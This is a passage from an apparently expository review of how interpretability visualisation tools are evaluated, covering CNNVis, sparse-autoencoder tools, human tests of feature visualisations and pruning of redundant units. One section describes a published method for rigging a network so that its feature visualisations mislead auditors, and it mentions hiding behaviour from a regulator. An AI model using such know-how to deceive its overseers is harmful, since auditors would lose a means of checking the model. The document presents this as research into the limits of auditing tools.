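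The companion paper describes a repair that was better checked. An expert noticed a sudden drop in how much the weights were changing in one group of layers of the base network, and traced it to units that always output zero. He proposed a "leaky" activation function, which lets a small fraction of each negative sum through instead of turning it into zero. The researchers tried eight different fractions, with five training runs for each. Six of the eight trained successfully, and all six had a lower average error than the original. The best reduced the average error from 11.45 per cent (standard deviation 0.33) to 10.07 per cent (standard deviation 0.09), a gain much too large to be luck. The paper also reports that the two largest fractions made training fail.

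The repair worked, but it is harder to say whether finding the problem required CNNVis, because a short script that lists every unit with zero activation on all classes would have found the silent units in both networks. The strongest argument for CNNVis is that a developer has to think of writing that script. E3 had printed a lot of debugging information, but apparently never the information that would have revealed the silent units. To learn whether E3's experience is typical, researchers would need to give some developers CNNVis and others the script, or a standard set of such scripts.

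### How 52 papers supported their claims

CNNVis is one of 52 papers that Subramonyam and Hullman analysed in their survey of visualisation for machine learning. They started with 259 papers from an earlier survey and found 155 more by keyword search. Of these 414, they kept the 76 that presented an interactive display, made clear how users could change something about a model, stated design goals and included some kind of evaluation. They took 52 of those 76. Both researchers coded the same five papers to settle what to record, then divided the sample, spending two to three hours on each paper.

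Most of the entries therefore rest on one person's judgement, and the sample does not include every paper. Leaving out papers with no evaluation also makes the field look more careful than it is. The researchers excluded papers that focus on trust and fairness too, which could have the opposite effect because some of those may have had good user studies.

All 52 papers relied on case-study evidence, either from sessions with experts or from stories about imaginary users. About two thirds (65.4 per cent) also reported users' opinions. Only eight (15.4 per cent) measured users' performance, such as their speed or accuracy on set tasks.

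Subramonyam and Hullman also looked at what came of the insights. In 27 papers, someone changed a model, its data or its training. An expert made the change in 15 of these, and the authors did in the other 12. Nineteen papers described or quantified the effect of an action on the model or the process of building it. More than 60 per cent therefore gave no concrete evidence of an effect, although most of the papers aimed for concrete improvements. CNNVis is in the better third by this standard.

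In several papers, the experts who judged the tool had also helped to design it. Subramonyam and Hullman compare this to overfitting. A tool adjusted for a year to suit six people will probably suit those six, just as a network does well on the images it trained on. Familiar datasets make the problem worse. Seven of the papers used the same ten-class photographs as CNNVis, and six used the handwritten digits. When a display showed a pattern that researchers had already found by other means, the makers often presented this as a success.

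Visualisation researchers in general evaluate their tools in similar ways. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 papers from a 2021 conference, on many subjects besides neural networks. In 22 of them, researchers observed an average of 4.7 real users working with the system, and only one of those 22 papers recorded how well the users did on a task. Three papers reported a controlled experiment against a baseline, with 18 participants on average. If 18 people are split into two groups of nine, the experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Yet 27 of the 30 papers listed their evaluation among their contributions.

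### Tools for sparse autoencoders

Nearly a decade after CNNVis, researchers who build displays for sparse autoencoders still evaluate them in much the same way. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for exploring language models that sort texts into categories. Its main idea is to rank features by their connection with the model's answers. For instance, a user can ask for the features most often active when the model mistakes a science story for a business story.

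Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each spent two hours with the researchers. They had a tutorial, practised on one model by answering questions that checked whether they could read the display, and then explored a news classifier for 30 minutes. Afterwards they gave an interview and rated the tool on a standard usability questionnaire, where it scored between 70 and 90 out of 100, with an average of 79. None of the students used a different tool or worked without one for comparison, and the researchers did not score the students' conclusions about the news classifier.

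The session helped find faults in the tool. It showed only a few words around each point where a feature was active, so the students sometimes could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the dataset had the wrong label. When a user copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature could behave differently because words outside the snippet had affected it in the original text. One student thought the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool. Kerrigan and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that the participants were not practitioners and that the rankings show which features go together with an answer, not which ones cause it.

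*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool with a built-in causal test. The user types in a concept, such as "plant", and the tool suggests layers and features that may represent it. The user can then *steer* the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, and see whether the text changes as expected. The tool's requirements came from the research literature and existing tools instead of interviews.

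Two experts provided the usage scenarios. One examined a feature with the automatic label "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found that it was also strongly active on a text in which "plant" meant a factory. Such a tool should help users find flaws like this in labels. The steering test that followed was less convincing. The expert gave the model the start of a sentence about a beautiful garden, and the model wrote more about plants when the feature was stronger and less when it was weaker. However, a model is likely to mention plants after such an opening anyway, and Li and colleagues do not report steering with an unrelated feature for comparison.

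They also ran a study with 12 computer science students, only three of whom had experience in explainability. Each student had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. Average ratings on the ten questionnaire items ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. The emotions task had a definite goal, so the researchers could have counted how many students reached it, timed them, and compared them with students who used an ordinary feature search. They report the ratings and comments instead, but conclude that ConceptViz "enhances interpretability research by streamlining the discovery and validation" of concepts, which is a claim about speed and accuracy.

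The evaluation of SAE Semantic Explorer involved no users. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present the tool in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. They built it partly because two-dimensional maps distort the distances between features, and they added a graph that links overlapping groups of similar features. They report only their own observations, including that features for food and for electronic devices are mixed together in early layers and more clearly separate in late ones, and that a search for "fox" keeps returning features about Fox News. The search compares the user's word with each feature's automatic label, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong label leads to a wrong result. They describe their examples as "a few representative cases" but do not explain how they chose them.

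Practice has changed a little. The students who tried SAEfarer and ConceptViz were not co-authors assessing their own tools, as far as the papers indicate, and questionnaires now allow some comparison between tools. Steering lets users test an idea inside the tool, which E2 could not do with his lookalike units. But none of the three papers includes a comparison with a baseline or a measure of how accurately people used the tool. The CNNVis study was better than all three in one respect, because its experts changed their networks and measured the result. Three papers are too few to represent the field, and the comparison of PatchLens with a rival tool shows that some researchers now run controlled studies.

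### The defence of design studies

Many visualisation researchers would say that these complaints apply the wrong standard to the papers. They see their work as *design studies*, in which researchers take a real problem that some experts have, build a display to solve it, check the display with those experts and reflect on what they learned. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that many of the papers they surveyed are closer to design studies than to controlled comparisons, and that it may be premature to expect the papers' results to generalise.

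One argument for design studies is that somebody has to explore before anyone can run a useful test. CNNVis, for example, went through early versions that would have been a waste of time to test in a controlled trial. Its makers first drew every connection as a separate curve, which the experts found too cluttered. The makers then bundled the curves by their position on the screen, but this didn't help because the experts wanted to see connections with similar weights together. A first version of the activation display also failed because the experts couldn't use it to compare units across classes.

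A case study can also show that success is possible, but a single success proves less than it seems to when the makers do not say how often they tried. E3's session would show something new if nobody had ever diagnosed a stalled network with a display like CNNVis. But suppose a tool leads to a useful finding in only one session in ten. Makers who run 20 sessions have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, chance of at least one success, and they will report the session that succeeded. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally did not explain how their examples were selected, and they ask future authors to report the time and effort it took to find them.

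Design studies are also defensible on practical grounds, because experts are scarce. Few people build new kinds of neural network, and those who do are busy. A study needs 63 participants in each group to detect a medium-sized effect, and most research teams cannot recruit that many experts. This is a good reason not to demand large trials of specialist tools.

Most of the checks missing from the CNNVis study required no extra experts, so a shortage of experts is not a good reason to skip them. Removing the lookalike units, replacing the green layers with a single layer, training each network five times and adding batch normalisation to the base network would have taken computing time and a little programming. The team could even have compared CNNVis with ordinary practice using the experts it already had. An expert with ten stalled training runs could diagnose five with CNNVis and five with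 the usual scripts, assigned at random. This would measure whether CNNVis helped, though only for that expert.

Wu and colleagues, one of whom co-authored the CNNVis paper, asked 17 visualisation researchers how they would answer common criticisms of such work. The researchers generally agreed that solving the experts' problem is the main contribution, but they also wanted papers to produce knowledge that others can use. One warned against overstating an application's scope. In *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study* (2019), Meyer and Dykes call for more rigorous design studies, judged by standards suited to such studies. They think that papers focus too much on working software that experts appreciate and too little on what the researchers learned.

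The defence works for limited claims. It is reasonable to conclude from the CNNVis papers that an expert can use the tool to find silent units in a network, that wide networks can contain units that look alike on the screen, and that six experts found bundles of similar weights more useful than bundles of neighbouring lines. Someone designing the next tool can build on these findings. But Liu and colleagues also write in their introduction that CNNVis allows "more rapid iteration and faster convergence in model construction". That claim compares how quickly people work with and without the tool, and they report no timings of either.

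## Do pictures of a unit tell people what it does?

E2 judged units in CNNVis largely by their image patches, and many other tools for image networks depend on similar pictures, so it matters whether people can tell what a unit does from such pictures. Researchers have tested this far more thoroughly than they have tested whole tools, partly because the question is narrow enough to put to hundreds of people online.

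### How the software makes a picture

Feature visualisations, the synthetic kind of picture, come from a process called *gradient ascent*. The gradient is a list with one number for each pixel, giving the rate at which the unit's activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. At each step, the software recalculates the gradient and adds a small multiple of it to the image:

new image = old image + step size × gradient

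The earlier example unit has a bias of 1 and weights of 0.5 and −3. Here its two inputs are pixels whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The gradient of the unit's sum is the two weights. If both pixels start at 0.5, a mid-grey, the sum is 1 + 0.25 − 1.5 = −0.25. Adding 0.1 times the gradient moves the pixels to 0.55 and 0.2, which raises the sum to 0.675. After ten such steps the first pixel is white, the second is black, and the sum is 1.5, the highest it can be. This is harder in a deep network because the gradient changes as the image changes, and the software may stop at an image that gives a higher sum than similar images but not the highest possible.

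The rules that keep the images from becoming noisy are a form of *regularisation*. Often the rule is a penalty, and the software maximises

activation − λ × penalty

where the penalty might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets how much that counts. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, describe other remedies, such as blurring the image or favouring patterns that survive when the software shifts it about. A method called MACO fixes the balance of coarse and fine detail at that of a typical photograph and only lets the software choose where the detail goes.

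These remedies make the picture easier to look at, but it then partly reflects the choices of the people who made it. The problem is worse when the picture is made with the help of a second network trained to generate realistic images. Görgün and colleagues point out that it is then unclear which details come from the network under study.

### Picking the more active photograph

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised a test whose answers can be scored as right or wrong. Participants see reference pictures for one GoogLeNet unit, typically nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They also see two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's range of activations and one from the bottom, and pick the one they think activates the unit strongly. Random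 guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers included natural photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic pictures, and people did better with the photographs. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time (±4 points) with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent (±2 points) with photographs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. They were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference pictures, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 91 per cent with photographs, a wider gap than in the first.

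Neither expertise nor the choice of units made a significant difference. People who knew image networks did about as well as people who did not, though with only 23 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference. Units that earlier authors had picked out as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, which is some evidence that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative.

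So synthetic pictures gave participants some information about what a unit does, but photographs gave them more. The test may favour photographs, however, because the reference photographs and the right answer both come from the photographs that activate the unit most. If a unit responds to fur, those photographs may all show dogs on lawns, and a participant can match the lawns without noticing the fur. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are supposed to cover how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test people on photographs, but participants could still get the right answer by matching the lawns.

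### Covering part of the photograph

Supporters of synthetic pictures say these isolate what activates a unit. Photographs of dogs usually show the eyes and the face together, so a viewer can't tell which matters, but a synthetic picture should contain only the part that does. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that anyone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict how the unit responds when that feature is hidden.

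They took photographs that strongly activate GoogLeNet units and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering a different part of each copy. In one copy the square sat where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants picked the copy that they thought still activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions:

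| Reference pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People did better than chance without any reference pictures, probably because they guessed that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores 63 per cent. The pictures raised scores about 7 points above unaided guessing and about 4 points above this rule, which requires no knowledge of the network. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the small gain, since two authors who took the whole test beat the crowd by only 1 to 6 points.

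This counts against the claim that synthetic pictures are much better at isolating causes. One kind could still be better than the other, because the margins of error allow a true difference of around five points in either direction.

Photographs no longer had their earlier lead. When the researchers repeated the original test online with some of the original units, photographs were ahead again, so the new task is a more likely explanation than the new participants. Photographs may have mostly helped people match scenes in the original test, or the covering test may be too hard to show a difference between the two kinds of picture. People did well on a unit that apparently responded to yellow and black, but for most units they were near chance or a little above it. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of the feature that matters.

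### Nine networks and an automatic participant

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and the methods for making synthetic pictures developed around it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the original two-photograph test to 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. About 30 people judged each unit.

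With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, and the differences between networks were small. People did worse with synthetic pictures in every network for which the researchers made them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers, a newer kind of network, because there was no accepted method for doing so. Part of the shortfall may be due to settings, since nobody had refined the method for the other networks as they had for GoogLeNet. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by using software to choose the most important settings for each network.

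None of the larger networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the smallest. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million weights, and the largest network has 89 million. The researchers had also hoped that larger networks would be easier to read, because a network with more units has less need to make each one respond to several things.

Tests like this are expensive. The researchers estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with software that judges how alike two images look, which other researchers had trained on human judgements. For each of the two test photographs, the software calculates a gap:

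gap = average similarity to strongly activating references − average similarity to weakly activating ones

It then estimates the probability of a right answer as

p = σ(α × (gap for the strongly activating photograph − gap for the weakly activating one))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the researchers set using 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

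The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units. Because the human figures are noisy, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. The researchers then used the software to pick out the units in two networks that it rated easiest and hardest, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the software rated the units before these participants were tested. The researchers also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and found that networks that classify images more accurately tend to have units that are harder to read.

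The software compares the pictures by how alike they look. It has no other information about the unit and no model of cause and effect, yet it predicts people's results almost as well as the noise in them allows. When the references are photographs, the original test may therefore largely measure whether a unit's top photographs look alike. That is useful to know, because such a unit is probably easier to describe, but someone can score well on the test without having worked out which part of the photograph matters.

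### Newer synthetic pictures

The synthetic pictures in those experiments came from 2017 methods or similar ones, which try to make the activation as high as possible. VITAL, proposed by Görgün and colleagues, instead records the range of activations that real images produce in several layers, then adjusts a synthetic image until it produces a similar range. For an inner unit, the real images can be the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most. VITAL also gives more weight to activations that contribute to that unit, so the picture for a dog-ear detector should not include the grass behind the dog.

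The researchers tested VITAL on 42 people with a protocol based on the covering test. For nine randomly chosen inner units of the network ResNet-50, people were right 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with the 2017 method. These percentages fit 126 answers per method, three from each participant, with 120, 112 and 110 correct. If so, VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers, a little under two standard errors even if every answer is independent, which is not quite true because the same people and units recur. The result is encouraging, but nine units are too few for it to be conclusive.

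The 95 per cent also cannot be compared with the earlier figures for photographs. The 2017 method scored 67 per cent in the original covering test and 87 per cent in the VITAL study, so the VITAL study's questions or units must have been easier, or its participants better at the task. The VITAL study also had no condition with photographs as references.

In a separate study, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures more highly than those of older methods. In one task, they judged how well a picture matched the photographs that most activate an inner unit. This task favoured VITAL, which builds its pictures from the statistics of such photographs. In a harder task, they described a picture of one of the network's output classes in their own words, without any hint. Their descriptions were closer to the class's name for VITAL's pictures than for the older methods' pictures. This is better evidence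 that VITAL's pictures are recognisable, but only for output classes.

| Test | People | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment (Borowski and colleagues) | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment (Borowski and colleagues) | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Covered photographs (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 50 per condition | 67% | 66–67% |
| Two photographs, nine networks (Zimmermann and colleagues) | over 1,900 | Lower than photographs | About 80% |
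| Covered photographs, newer pictures (Görgün and colleagues) | 42 | 87–95% | Not tested |

In these direct comparisons, photographs have done better or about as well. A tool that can show only one kind of picture should therefore show photographs, at least until someone compares them with VITAL. Photographs are also easier to provide, because the software only has to run a collection of images through the network and sort them.

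The best remaining argument for synthetic pictures is that photographs can only reveal what is in the collection. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) describes a unit that seemed to respond to spiders when shown in a synthetic picture, although the photographs that activated it most strongly gave no hint of them. The method uses a network trained on captioned images from the web to steer the picture towards a chosen class. This makes the picture easier to recognise, but some of the spider may have come from the steering. A developer could check by measuring the unit's response to photographs of spiders.

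### Can the picture be wrong?

People may read a picture correctly and still be misled. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by altering networks so that their synthetic pictures had nothing to do with how they handled photographs. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a detector, E, and trained it to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then wired up three more units, where k is a large constant and f turns negative numbers into zero:

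B = f(D − k × E)

C = f(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so the large k makes B 0, and A equals F. When the input is a synthetic image, E is 0, C is 0, and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

In GoogLeNet, the researchers used this trick to give every unit in the last layer the picture of a different unit. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change, they could make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. A second trick, used in ResNet-50, needs no detector. It adds units that are inactive for photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that synthetic images reach. This gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

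Developers have little reason to do this to their own networks, but a company might want to hide something from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor cannot rely on feature visualisations.

They also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a synthetic picture of a cat shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic pictures scored near 0, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a photograph of a cat. The similarity rose only in the last third.

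Geirhos and colleagues conclude from this that the pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. That seems right for the intermediate steps, but the pictures may still be accurate about what the final unit responds to. A line drawing of a cat might do badly on the same test because it has no fur or shading, yet a person could still correctly infer from it that the unit responds to cats.

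A cruder check is to have the network classify the pictures generated from it. Görgün and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, which put 21 per cent of the pictures from the 2017 method into the class they were supposed to show, 29 per cent of those from MACO and 99.9 per cent of those from VITAL. VITAL might also do better on the layer-by-layer check, because it is designed to match the activations of real images in several layers.

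No method that shows only the extremes can guarantee a correct impression of how a unit responds to other images. The two-pixel unit from earlier has its highest sum, 1.5, when the first pixel is white and the second black, and its lowest, −2, when the colours are reversed. A second unit, with weights of 3 and −0.5 and a bias of −1.5, has the same highest and lowest sums for the same two images, so the two units have identical pictures. But if both pixels are black, the first unit's sum is 1, near its maximum, while the second's is −1.5, near its minimum.

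Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any unit in a neural network, there could be another with the same extreme images and the same extreme values, and a person who knew only those could not be sure of predicting its other activations better than by always guessing the midpoint. The proof concerns the worst case. Training does not pick networks at random from all those that are mathematically possible, and Borowski's participants did learn something from the pictures. The proof is a reason to check an impression formed from the pictures, and much the same reasoning applies to a page of top photographs. The researchers recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always with other evidence.

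### Pictures of a network that has learned nothing

A control with random weights tests whether a picture depends on what the network has learned. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the analysis. If the new picture looks just as good, the original is not evidence of learning. Adebayo and colleagues introduced checks of this kind in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision. Geirhos and colleagues recount that many saliency methods failed simple checks, and that researchers then began developing more reliable methods.

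The automated version of the two-photograph test offers a similar control for pictures of units. Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 before, during and after training. The untrained network already scored above chance. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, so the photographs that most activated any one unit tended to look alike. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell for most of the remaining 99 passes while the network became better at classifying. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

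The pictures of the untrained network can correctly show that a unit responds to blue, even though its weights are random. A score well above 50 per cent therefore does not prove that a unit has learned anything, let alone anything the network needs. Researchers who want to know what training added should compare the score with that of an untrained copy.

A comparison like this would also be useful for sparse autoencoders, whose features are supposed to be easier to read than single units. In a first, exploratory test on image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in score between a layer's own units and the features from two kinds of autoencoder. The score may have missed a difference, because it only measures whether the top images look alike.

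### What a right answer leaves open

The standard test is as easy as possible because it uses the photographs that activate a unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues made it harder for two of their nine networks by choosing less extreme test photographs and keeping the same reference pictures. At the first step, they took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile, so only one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more. People's accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic pictures.

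The 99th percentile is still very high. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than the test photograph. The researchers also checked that the units' activations tapered off smoothly, and saw no sign that a unit behaves differently at the very top of its range than just below it. So people who had looked at a unit's most extreme pictures often couldn't say how it would respond to a merely unusual image. Feature pages for language models may well have the same weakness, since they also emphasise the texts in which a feature is most active.

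The test also deals with one unit at a time, although many units respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit near the end of an image network that responds to both apples and sports pitches. A participant who saw apples and pitches among the reference photographs could easily answer correctly by picking a new apple over a photograph of something else, without learning why the unit responds to both or how later layers tell them apart.

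O'Mahony and colleagues separated the unit's responses to apples and football pitches by taking the 100 photographs that activated it most and grouping them by the activations they produced across the whole layer. Averaging the activations in each group gave a direction, and the synthetic picture for each direction was clearer than the unit's own. One showed round shapes with a hollow like the one around an apple's stem, and the other showed large green squares. Eight people, three of them specialists, then each answered four odd-one-out questions using images for directions the method had found, and made no mistakes. That is far better than guessing, but the study was small, and images as different as apples and football pitches are easy to tell apart.

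Finally, the test measures whether people recognise a pattern, but developers usually want to use what they recognise. In Ju and colleagues' proposed debugging method, software finds the units most responsible for a network's mistakes, and the developer looks at pictures of them. In one of their examples, a network was trained on so many images of fireboats spraying water that it treats a jet of water as a sign of a fireboat, even when there is no boat. A picture helps if the developer recognises the jet of water, realises that the network relies on it too much, and makes a change that reduces the mistakes.

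A study could test this by planting such false associations in several networks and giving some developers synthetic pictures, some the top photographs and some only the list of mistakes. The researchers would count how many associations each group found and how many repairs worked. Synthetic pictures might do better in this test than they have so far, because a developer looking for a fault does not need to predict the unit's activation for every photograph, and one strange detail may be enough to suggest what to check next.

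## Can a tool find redundant parts of a network?

Finding redundancy should be the easiest claimed use to test, because anyone can remove the supposedly redundant units and measure the effect. But "redundant" has several meanings, and toolmakers often show that units are redundant in one sense and conclude that they are redundant in another. For example, Liu and colleagues reported that a wide network contained units that looked alike, but did not report trying to remove them.

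### Three meanings of redundancy

Two units *look alike* if their pictures on the screen resemble each other. This resemblance depends partly on the kind of picture and on who is looking.

Two units *correlate* if their activations rise and fall together. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. If two units have activations aᵢ and bᵢ on input i, with averages ā and b̄, then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

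The coefficient is 1 if *b* is always a fixed positive multiple of *a* plus a constant, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship between them.

A unit is *removable* if the network does its job about as well without it. The ablation test sets the unit's activation to zero and calculates

importance = |loss with the unit silenced − loss with the unit intact|

In the stricter version of the test, researchers leave the remaining weights unchanged, so the result shows how much the existing network depends on the unit. In the more lenient version, they adjust the remaining weights, by calculation or further training, before testing the network. The result then shows whether the rest of the network could work without the unit, which is what an engineer who wants a smaller network needs to know.

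### Two small examples

Suppose that unit b always has the same activation as unit a, and that a unit in the next layer computes 0.5 × a + 1 × b. When a and b are both 2, the sum is 3. Deleting b reduces it to 1, so b fails the strict test even though it is a perfect duplicate. But if an engineer adds b's outgoing weight to a's, the next unit computes 1.5 × a, which is 3 again. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *In situ TensorView*, derive the general rule. If a and b are approximately equal, then

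f(w₁a + w₂b + bias) ≈ f((w₁ + w₂)a + bias)

This *weight folding* has to be done for every unit that b feeds. It also requires a and b to have equal activations, which a perfect correlation does not guarantee. If b is always twice a, then r is still 1, but the right new weight is 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5, not the 1.5 that comes from adding the weights.

A high correlation can also hide a difference that the network needs. Suppose that a and b each have a variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean) and correlate at 0.95. The next layer uses only the difference between them, a − b, which has a variance of

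1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1

Two units, a and b, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.95 would look nearly identical on most displays. But if the next layer uses their difference, a − b, removing either unit destroys nearly all of this signal. The best straight-line estimate of a − b from a alone is 0.05 × a, which captures only 2.5 per cent of the variance of the difference, so readjusting the weight on a cannot make up for the loss of b. If the next layer used the sum a + b instead, a alone would capture 97.5 per cent of the variance, and b would be almost entirely redundant.

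Neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same brightness, yet an edge detector in an image network works by subtracting one from the other. A correlation of 0.95 between two units therefore does not show that one can replace the other, because that depends on how later layers use them. Garcia, Falcão and colleagues likewise say in *A Methodology for Neural Network Architectural Tuning Using Activation Occurrence Maps* that no exact threshold of similarity makes two units redundant.

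### What happened when makers removed parts

Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018), in *DeepEyes*, present a tool that displays a network while it trains. It helps users find units that never respond, units that respond to everything, and pairs that respond alike. The similarity of a pair is

similarity = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

which is 1 only if the activations are equal. If b is always twice a, the similarity is 0.5, so this measure suits weight folding better than correlation does.

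DeepEyes showed that ten of the 20 units in the first layer of a network for handwritten digits had very low activations early in training. The researchers cut this layer to ten units and a later one from 500 to 100, and both designs reached 98.2 per cent accuracy. However, they appear to have trained the smaller design from scratch instead of deleting the flagged units from the trained network. The result shows that the original design was larger than necessary, but not that DeepEyes had identified the right units to remove.

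The second example is more persuasive. In a network that detects dividing cells in images of tumours, the map for a layer of 100 units just before the output already showed the two classes well separated. The researchers removed this layer and retrained the network, which reached the same 95.9 per cent accuracy as before. The network's designers then told them that they had also found the layer unnecessary, after several blind modifications, so DeepEyes might have saved them some trial and error.

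Searching for units that respond to every input is riskier. DeepEyes counts a unit as active if its activation exceeds half the highest activation in the layer. A unit that is active on every input can still carry information to the next layer, because the amount by which it exceeds that threshold can vary.

In situ TensorView also works during training. Chen and colleagues used it on a small digit-recognition network, where it marked groups of first-layer units with correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99. They kept one unit from each of three groups, which reduced the layer from 16 units to 12. The reduced network reached 99.17 per cent accuracy, but they give no figure for the full network, so readers cannot tell whether removing the units lowered accuracy. In a larger network, VGG16, they found units with almost identical pictures but did not try merging them.

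The correlations in TensorView are also less informative than they seem. The software first sums each unit's activations at each position over a batch of images, so two units that respond to different digits in the middle of the image could correlate strongly. Chen and colleagues also admit that some pictures are very hard to compare by eye, and they tell users to trust the correlation where the pictures seem to disagree with it. In those cases the pictures contribute little to finding duplicate units.

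Garcia and colleagues instead map how often each unit is active at each position in the image, separately for each class. Among units with similar maps, they keep the one that best distinguishes the classes and delete the rest. In a digit-recognition network, they kept five of the 16 units in the first layer, froze that layer's weights, and retrained the later layers for one pass through the training images. Accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. They then pruned the second layer, and accuracy rose to 97.69 per cent.

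| Network and tool | What the makers cut | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepEyes | First layer from 20 units to 10, later layer from 500 to 100 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Dividing cells, DeepEyes | A layer of 100 units | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Digits, TensorView | First layer from 16 to 12 | Not reported | 99.17% |
| Digits, Garcia and colleagues | First layer from 16 to 5 | 96.96% | 96.93% |
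| Photographs, Garcia and colleagues | First layer from 64 to 20 | 80.54% | 81.20% |
| Photographs, Garcia and colleagues | Sixth layer from 64 to 35 | 80.54% | 80.43% |

Freezing the first layer was a good precaution because it prevented the surviving units from learning to replace the deleted ones. But the later layers could adapt, and the researchers do not report also giving the original network an extra pass of training. The small gains may come from that extra training or from luck.

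These results show that the networks had redundant parts, which is not surprising. *CNNPruner* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites an automatic method that removed about 92 per cent of the weights of VGG16. When so much of a network is redundant, many different choices of what to remove might do no lasting harm once the rest has been retrained. Garcia and colleagues cite studies in which pruned networks often did about as well as networks of the same reduced size trained from scratch. None of the three teams removed randomly chosen units for comparison, so it is unclear how much their tools helped them choose.

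Garcia and colleagues ran one ablation without retraining. For each class of photograph, they silenced the sixth-layer units that favoured that class, and accuracy on the class dropped. When they silenced the other units instead, accuracy rose. This is some evidence that their maps identify units that matter for a class. The rise is hard to interpret, though, because they measured accuracy only on photographs of that class. A network left with only the units that favour cats might label every photograph a cat, which would raise its accuracy on cat photographs even if it could no longer distinguish cats from other classes.

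### Do people see the groups?

In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) tested whether people agree that grouped units belong together. Their tool first groups units in GoogLeNet that respond most strongly to many of the same images, then compares where in those images the units are active. The second step can separate units that respond to the same images but do different jobs. For example, it separated curve detectors for different orientations that the first step had grouped together.

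In the study, 244 people recruited online saw image patches for six units at a time. Most sets had five units from one group and one random unit, and some had six random units. People picked out the units that seemed to belong together, if any did. They included the one random unit 11.8 per cent of the time when the tool had made the group, and 6.1 per cent when the researchers had picked the group by hand. In the sets of six random units, the error rate was 30.6 per cent.

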